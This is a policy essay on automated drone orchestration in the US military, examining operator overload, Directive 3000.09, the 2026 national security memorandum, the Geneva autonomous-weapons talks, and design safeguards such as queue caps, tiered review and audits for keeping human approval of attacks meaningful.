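The Pentagon is expanding its drone fleet while many of these questions remain open. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports a plan to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of one competition. The Department of War has also put all its uncrewed programmes under one manager who reports to the deputy secretary, acknowledging that the United States has been slow to field such systems on a large scale.

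The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is the programme most directly aimed at coordination overload. The Defense Innovation Unit launched it on 13 January 2026 with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, another Pentagon organisation, and gave companies until 25 January to apply. Participants must pass each of a series of increasingly difficult rounds to stay in the programme, and those that succeed can move straight to further contracts.

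Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wanted commanders to state their aims, limits, timing and priorities in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also called for greater speed and tempo, and said that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Speed and understanding can conflict. In the studies of operator workload, people who supervised more drones tended to know less about each one.

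In November, Newsroom America reported that the department would publish the results when the challenge finished. The number of vehicles per operator will mean little unless the results also show what the operators decided and how many of the software's mistakes they caught.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. According to Vincent, it will have powers similar to those of a military service, and the Pentagon aims to establish it by 1 October 2027, once Congress passes the necessary legislation. Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will prepare for it by bringing operators and companies together to adapt equipment quickly. Each military department is also creating career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare.

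Hegseth justified the command mainly by the need to adapt, and Ukraine's experience supports that argument. A force that can change its drones every two weeks has an advantage even if a person flies each one. Orchestration software is necessary only when a commander wants a few operators to control many machines acting together. RAND's model and the DASH trials support buying planning software for that purpose, but they don't show how many drones to buy or whether a new command would use them better.

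Once the drones arrive, though, they become a reason to buy the software. The Defense Innovation Unit cites the growing arsenal to justify the orchestrator, and the Department of War cites adversaries' production to justify the arsenal. Companies that sell these systems have an interest in continued buying. Hegseth appointed Palmer Luckey of Anduril, which makes military drones, as one of three co-directors of a project to identify the technologies that future wars will require. Luckey may well be a good judge of the technology, but he has a financial interest in how much of it the military buys.

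### Whether rivals have to follow

The argument from rivalry can be put in simple terms. Let a be the advantage that one side gains by automating while its rival doesn't, and c the cost of automating, including mistaken attacks and accidental escalation. If the rival loses as much as the first side gains, and the advantages cancel when both automate, the results are:

| | Rival doesn't automate | Rival automates |
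|---|---|---|
| We don't automate | 0 | −a |
| We automate | a − c | −c |

If a is 10 and c is 4, each side does better by automating, regardless of what the other does, and both end up at −4 instead of 0. If a is 3 and c is still 4, each does better by not automating. The pressure to automate therefore depends on whether a is larger than c, which may vary between the tasks a force could automate.

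The evidence suggests that *a* is large for drafting plans and matching units. The drawbacks can stay fairly small if officers still have time to check the results. There is much less evidence about removing the human decision. A commander chose the course of action in the mosaic games, and the Air Force's stated aim in DASH was to leave the final decision to people. Neither the games nor DASH measured what a force would gain by letting software authorise attacks.

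Governments may act before anyone measures whether a is larger than c. A government that believes it is will automate, even if mistaken, and its rival may take the purchase as proof that automation works. Analysts can't tell from drone production figures how much command an adversary has automated, because a million drones with a million pilots would not be a machine-coordinated force. Adversaries' drone production is still a good reason to worry about drone defences and factories.

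The evidence about China has a similar gap. Clark and colleagues describe the Chinese military as linking long-range sensors and precision weapons into a "system of systems" that attacks weak points in American forces. They also think Chinese, Russian and American strategies are moving towards a contest over decisions. This is evidence that China wants to disrupt American command, and a sensible reason to prepare for jamming, but it doesn't establish that Chinese commanders let software assign their units, still less authorise attacks.

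The first side to automate would not necessarily keep its lead. Clark and colleagues cite two contests of the Second World War, one between Allied bombers and German air defences and the other between German submarines and the forces hunting them. In both, each new technique tended to stay useful for less time than the one before it. They conclude that the side that can adapt faster is more likely to win. This history suggests that an early lead in orchestration software would also be temporary, which weakens the case for rushing the software into service and makes it more important to be able to update it quickly.

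A better wargame could estimate the effect of automating the decision to attack. Two live teams would have the same units and software, but one would have to spend five minutes checking each attack, while the other could let the software authorise it. In 2020, Clark and colleagues recommended using a live opponent in future games. The organisers would also need to include civilians, decoys and friendly aircraft, or the team that skipped the checks would gain speed without any penalty for its mistakes.

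## Which rules and designs could keep human control real

The Patriot operators who shot down the Tornado in 2003 needed another source of information more than another approval. Officers at the coastal headquarters in the launcher hunt may have plenty of information but only 30 seconds to read it, so they need a shorter queue. Most of the rules governments are now writing concern weapons that attack without anybody's approval. If the overload argument is right, people will still approve attacks, but their approval will mean very little.

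### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Breaking Defense reported that it replaced a 2012 version without adding major new limits. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme, quotes an official calling the revision "a clarification, not a major change".

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised it for keeping this ambiguity. The vague wording lets one rule cover both a ship's gun that has six seconds to react and a strike that a staff has planned for days. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of decisions per operator, so an officer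 who gets 30 seconds for each attack can't show that the headquarters has broken a limit.

Other parts are more specific and require displays to make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. That might have helped in the F/A-18 shootdown, where an officer ordered a Patriot battery to ready its launchers but did not intend it to fire. The armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour.

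A new autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. It also exempts supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from urgent or saturation attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles have a similar exemption, which doesn't require the attack to be urgent or large. A gun on one of the uncrewed boats could therefore shoot down approaching drones automatically without a senior review, provided an operator could stop it before it did unacceptable damage.

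These reviews delay purchases but take no time during a fight. They also cover only part of the government. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### Whether the directive covers software that assigns targets

Suppose the orchestration software proposes that a certain boat attack a certain truck, and an officer approves. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that point out potential targets to an operator and rank the selected ones, as long as the operator decides which to attack. If the software counts as part of the weapon system, the duties on testing, displays and training apply to it, but the senior review does not. If the navy buys it separately as a headquarters program, even those duties may not apply, because the directive excludes systems that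 aren't weapon systems.

Suppose the commander writes an order that lets the boats attack any missile launcher on a deserted stretch of coast. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but a general type of target doesn't qualify. So the boats would count as autonomous weapons and need the senior review.

The directive is thus stricter about the commander who thought for an afternoon than about an officer who approves 120 attacks an hour without reading them. Strictness makes sense in the first case because the boats might meet something the commander hadn't foreseen. But overload produces the second case, and the officer's formal approval is enough to exempt those attacks from the senior review.

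### What the 2026 memorandum ordered

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum set the same deadline for a classified annex and a policy on governing AI in national security systems. It gave agencies 120 days to produce standard testing methods and a training curriculum.

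Those deadlines fell on 3 September and 3 October. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide, although officials may have issued some of the other documents secretly. The Pentagon's organisational changes have been more visible. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on new guidance for setting up the command Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

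The memorandum calls for AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor how it works and what results from it, and "take corrective action as needed". A headquarters that reviewed each night's strikes the next morning and then adjusted its software might satisfy this definition, even if nobody could have stopped a strike. The memorandum neither repeats nor cancels the directive's phrase about human judgment. Much depends on whether the updated directive keeps both requirements.

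Enforcement stays mostly inside the armed forces. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that the memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for AI. It also requires that no company be able to disable or materially change a system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, and agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Earlier in the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

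The government has a reasonable argument, since a commander can't rely on software that its maker might switch off during a battle. But that leaves the organisation that wants faster attacks to restrain itself, and it has few people for the job. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible military AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Congress could write firmer limits into law. A Senate panel has approved some rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but its approval doesn't make them law.

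### Treating the kill chain as a weapon

In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande propose extending the directive to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or runs as software that commands many munitions. Without this change, reviewers could test every boat separately and never test the program that decides where the boats strike. Only a test of the whole group would reveal the problem in the earlier example, where two destroyers each followed their rules correctly but together wasted half their interceptors.

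The proposal may cover too much. Bondar and Mande write that the directive should apply to any agent in the military whose actions can lead to killing or destruction. That could include a program that schedules fuel deliveries, since boats without fuel can't attack. If senior officials had to review every such program, they would be overloaded too and might approve most of them without much thought.

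The main definition, by contrast, is too narrow to prevent nominal approval, because a headquarters could avoid falling under it by having an officer click "approve" every 30 seconds.

Frequent software updates are another difficulty. The current directive requires a new review when a change to an autonomous weapon's algorithms takes it substantially beyond what officials have approved. Ukraine has fielded new uncrewed systems after as little as two weeks of testing and approval. A force could lose much of that speed if each major software update needed two rounds of senior review. Reviewers could reduce the delay by approving a range of changes in advance, but they would have to predict which changes would be safe.

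It is also unclear who would submit a kill chain for review. According to Bondar and Mande, the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps are building separate systems on top of Maven or beside it, while drone makers supply their own orchestration software. A chain that used an Army drone, a Navy boat and two companies' programs might have no single owner. Bondar and Mande propose making one organisation responsible for a common, government-owned system. This would make accountability clearer, though one faulty update could then affect every service.

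*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favors updating the existing definitions. One modest update would apply the directive's requirements for testing, displays and training to any software that nominates targets, whatever the Pentagon calls it. Officials could reserve the senior review for software that can attack without approval. This would slow decisions in a fight only slightly, because most of the work happens beforehand, but it would not give the officers more time.

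### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so a few objectors can block what most of them want.

Support for international rules was broad before the November 2026 conference. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted to move faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft in 2027. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous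 weapons*.

The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement on autonomous weapons, and Russia also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). On 21 November, governments agreed to start developing rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. Ziegler stresses in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

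The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants governments to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people directly. All other autonomous weapons would face limits on their targets, area, duration and scale. Armed forces could use them only where no civilians or civilian objects were present, and people would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) accepted the existing draft as a good basis for negotiations but objected that it contained no ban on targeting people directly.

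Limits on scale and duration work because they multiply. In the earlier example, twelve drones searching for six hours made about 1.4 mistakes on average. If a rule allows only four drones for two hours, the expected number falls to 0.16:

expected mistakes = drones × harmless vehicles an hour × hours × error rate = 4 × 200 × 2 × 0.0001 = 0.16

Using a third as many drones for a third as long cuts the number of mistakes to a ninth. But the drones also inspect a ninth as many vehicles, so the launcher is more likely to escape. Confining the drones to areas without civilians prevents mistakes with less loss of effectiveness where such areas exist, as at sea, but rules out many attacks elsewhere.

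Each government would have to enforce these limits on its own forces. An inspector who finds a wrecked drone may be unable to tell whether anyone approved its last attack, and a software update could remove a time limit after an inspection. Armed forces have long experience with similar limits in air defence, but much less with searches over land. The limits also wouldn't help the officer who has 30 seconds for each approval, because they don't cover decision-support software.

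### Giving officers fewer decisions

A headquarters could deal with the queue more directly through staffing and design. Researchers have tested parts of some of these measures, mostly in laboratories.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Who could enforce it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on proposals per officer | Too little time for each check | The next headquarters up, through software settings | Workload experiments, but no known wartime trial |
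| Tiered queue | Trivial decisions crowd out grave ones | The commander, with legal advisers | Air defence crews already mix manual and automatic modes |
| Limit on armed units | More machines than officers can supervise | Congress when buying, commanders when deploying | Small fan-out experiments |
| Stated confidence and reasons | Officers can't see why the software chose a target | Buyers and testers | Mixed results for explanations |
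| Evidence before recommendation | Officers defer to the machine's first choice | Software designers | Supported indirectly by experiments on bad advice |
| Audits and planted errors | Nobody notices that checking has stopped | Inspectors outside the unit | Established in other fields, little public evidence for targeting |
| Crew training | Officers don't know when to doubt the system | The armed services | Suggestive differences between cadets and civilians |
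| Slower defaults | Attacks go ahead because time ran out | Lawmakers and senior commanders | Little direct testing |

A cap works best below an officer's full capacity. An officer who does nothing but five-minute checks can finish 12 an hour. If proposals arrive at random times, the standard formula for a single queue with a fixed checking time gives the average wait before a check begins:

average wait = checking time × u ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

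Here u is the share of the officer's time that the checks fill. At eight proposals an hour, u is two thirds and the average wait is five minutes. At 11 an hour, the wait is 27.5 minutes. At 12, the queue keeps growing. Capping the rate at eight instead of 11 drops three proposals an hour, but the rest get a decision after ten minutes on average, including the check, instead of more than half an hour. If most launchers move within 20 minutes, the officer may stop more of them with the cap than without it.

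Letting the software choose which eight proposals the officer sees is dangerous because it gives the software's ranking even more power than before. The headquarters could fill one of the eight places with a proposal drawn at random from those the software held back, which would help officers notice if it kept leaving out something important.

A tiered queue gives more time to decisions with more serious consequences. In the earlier example, leaving routine proposals to software gave the four officers five minutes for each of 24 attacks. If four of those attacks were close to civilians, the officers could spend 15 minutes on each of them and three minutes on each of the other 20. The total time stays the same, but some launchers near villages will get away because those decisions take longer.

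A tiered queue fails if the software sorts a case wrongly. If an old map shows a school as a barracks, the attack goes into the fast queue, where the officer has the least time to find the mistake. The sorting would therefore have to come after a separate check for schools, hospitals and recent civilian movement that uses a source other than the map.

Limiting the size of the force to what its officers can supervise addresses the cause of the overload. In the fan-out example, one officer could supervise six armed boats only by checking them without a break. With four boats, the checks take two thirds of the officer's time, just below the 70 per cent at which performance tends to drop. At four boats per officer, ten armed boats would need three officers on duty, and 100 would need 25.

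A navy could follow this rule without buying fewer boats by keeping some in reserve, or by using them to carry supplies and sensors with their weapons switched off. But this reduces the force's firepower, and commanders who are losing will want to arm every boat. Congress could refuse to fund more armed boats than the navy has trained officers for, though it can't easily control how many a commander activates during a war.

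### Making each check count

More time won't help an officer who accepts the software's first choice. The students in the Tomahawk experiment had no backlog and still did worse when the recommendation was wrong. A better display might show the evidence first and reveal the software's recommendation only after the officer enters a provisional judgment. If this adds one minute to a five-minute check, an officer can do 10 checks an hour instead of 12.

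Showing officers how confident the software is can help if the figures are accurate. When software marks 100 trucks as 90 per cent likely to be launchers, about 90 should turn out to be launchers. Confirming this requires finding out what the trucks really were, which may be impossible deep in enemy territory. New decoys can also make last week's figures worthless. A display reading "90 per cent in tests, but we have not seen this kind of decoy before" would be much more useful to an officer than the number alone. An officer can read it in a few seconds, whereas a long explanation might take up all the time available for the check and still be wrong.

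Audits take almost no time during a fight if the software records what it proposed, what the officer saw, how long the officer took and what happened afterwards. Inspectors should examine approvals as closely as refusals, or officers will learn to approve proposals to avoid scrutiny. Bondar and Mande also want systematic analysis after missions, including how the software behaves and where it fails. Such records would have made it much easier to settle the disputes about Lavender and the school in Minab.

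Airports already test their security staff by inserting pictures of weapons into scanner images of ordinary bags. If one proposal in 50 contained a planted error, the officers' workload would rise by about 2 per cent. An officer who reviews eight proposals an hour for eight hours would see about 1.3 tests per shift, so inspectors would need about eight shifts to collect ten results. They could detect a gradual decline in the officer's performance this way, but not exhaustion on a particular night.

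Training takes no time during combat, but it takes crews away from other duties. Crews need to practice planning attacks with the software off, or they will lose the skills that let them question it. They also need exercises with civilian aircraft, faulty transponders and plausible but wrong answers, which the Patriot crews of 2003 had largely gone without. Memorandum 11's curriculum could include both kinds of practice, but a course on how to use AI would not be enough. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that training didn't prevent automation bias, so a force shouldn't give each officer more boats just because the officer has a training certificate.

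### What happens when time runs out

When an operator is too overloaded to respond, the system's default determines what happens to the people targeted. In one version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the software fired unless the operator refused within 30 seconds. If an overloaded officer misses such a deadline, somebody may die in an attack that nobody considered. If the proposal expires instead, the force loses an opportunity to attack. In the launcher hunt, letting proposals expire is usually safer for civilians, although an escaped launcher might be used to kill people later.

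For a ship under missile attack, expiry could mean that everyone aboard dies, so it makes sense to let the captain choose automatic fire within narrow limits set beforehand. Decisions about a strike beside a hospital, or the first attack in a crisis, should not be automatic. They could wait for a senior officer who understands the political situation, even if that takes half an hour and the target leaves.

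A minimum time is easier to enforce than a careful decision. ARI wants the law to require at least five seconds, which would prevent instant approval but is too short for anyone to check a map, recent photographs and the position of civilians. Five minutes would allow a proper check, but an officer could spend that time on something else, so the timer needs to be combined with a limit on the queue.

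Any commander who can change these defaults with one click may do so when they matter most. The software could instead require consent from a superior outside the immediate fight and record that person's name and reasons. If communications failed, the stricter setting would remain in force, except for defence against incoming weapons. Some commanders would still find ways around this requirement, but someone would have to answer for any change that reduced careful approval to a formality.
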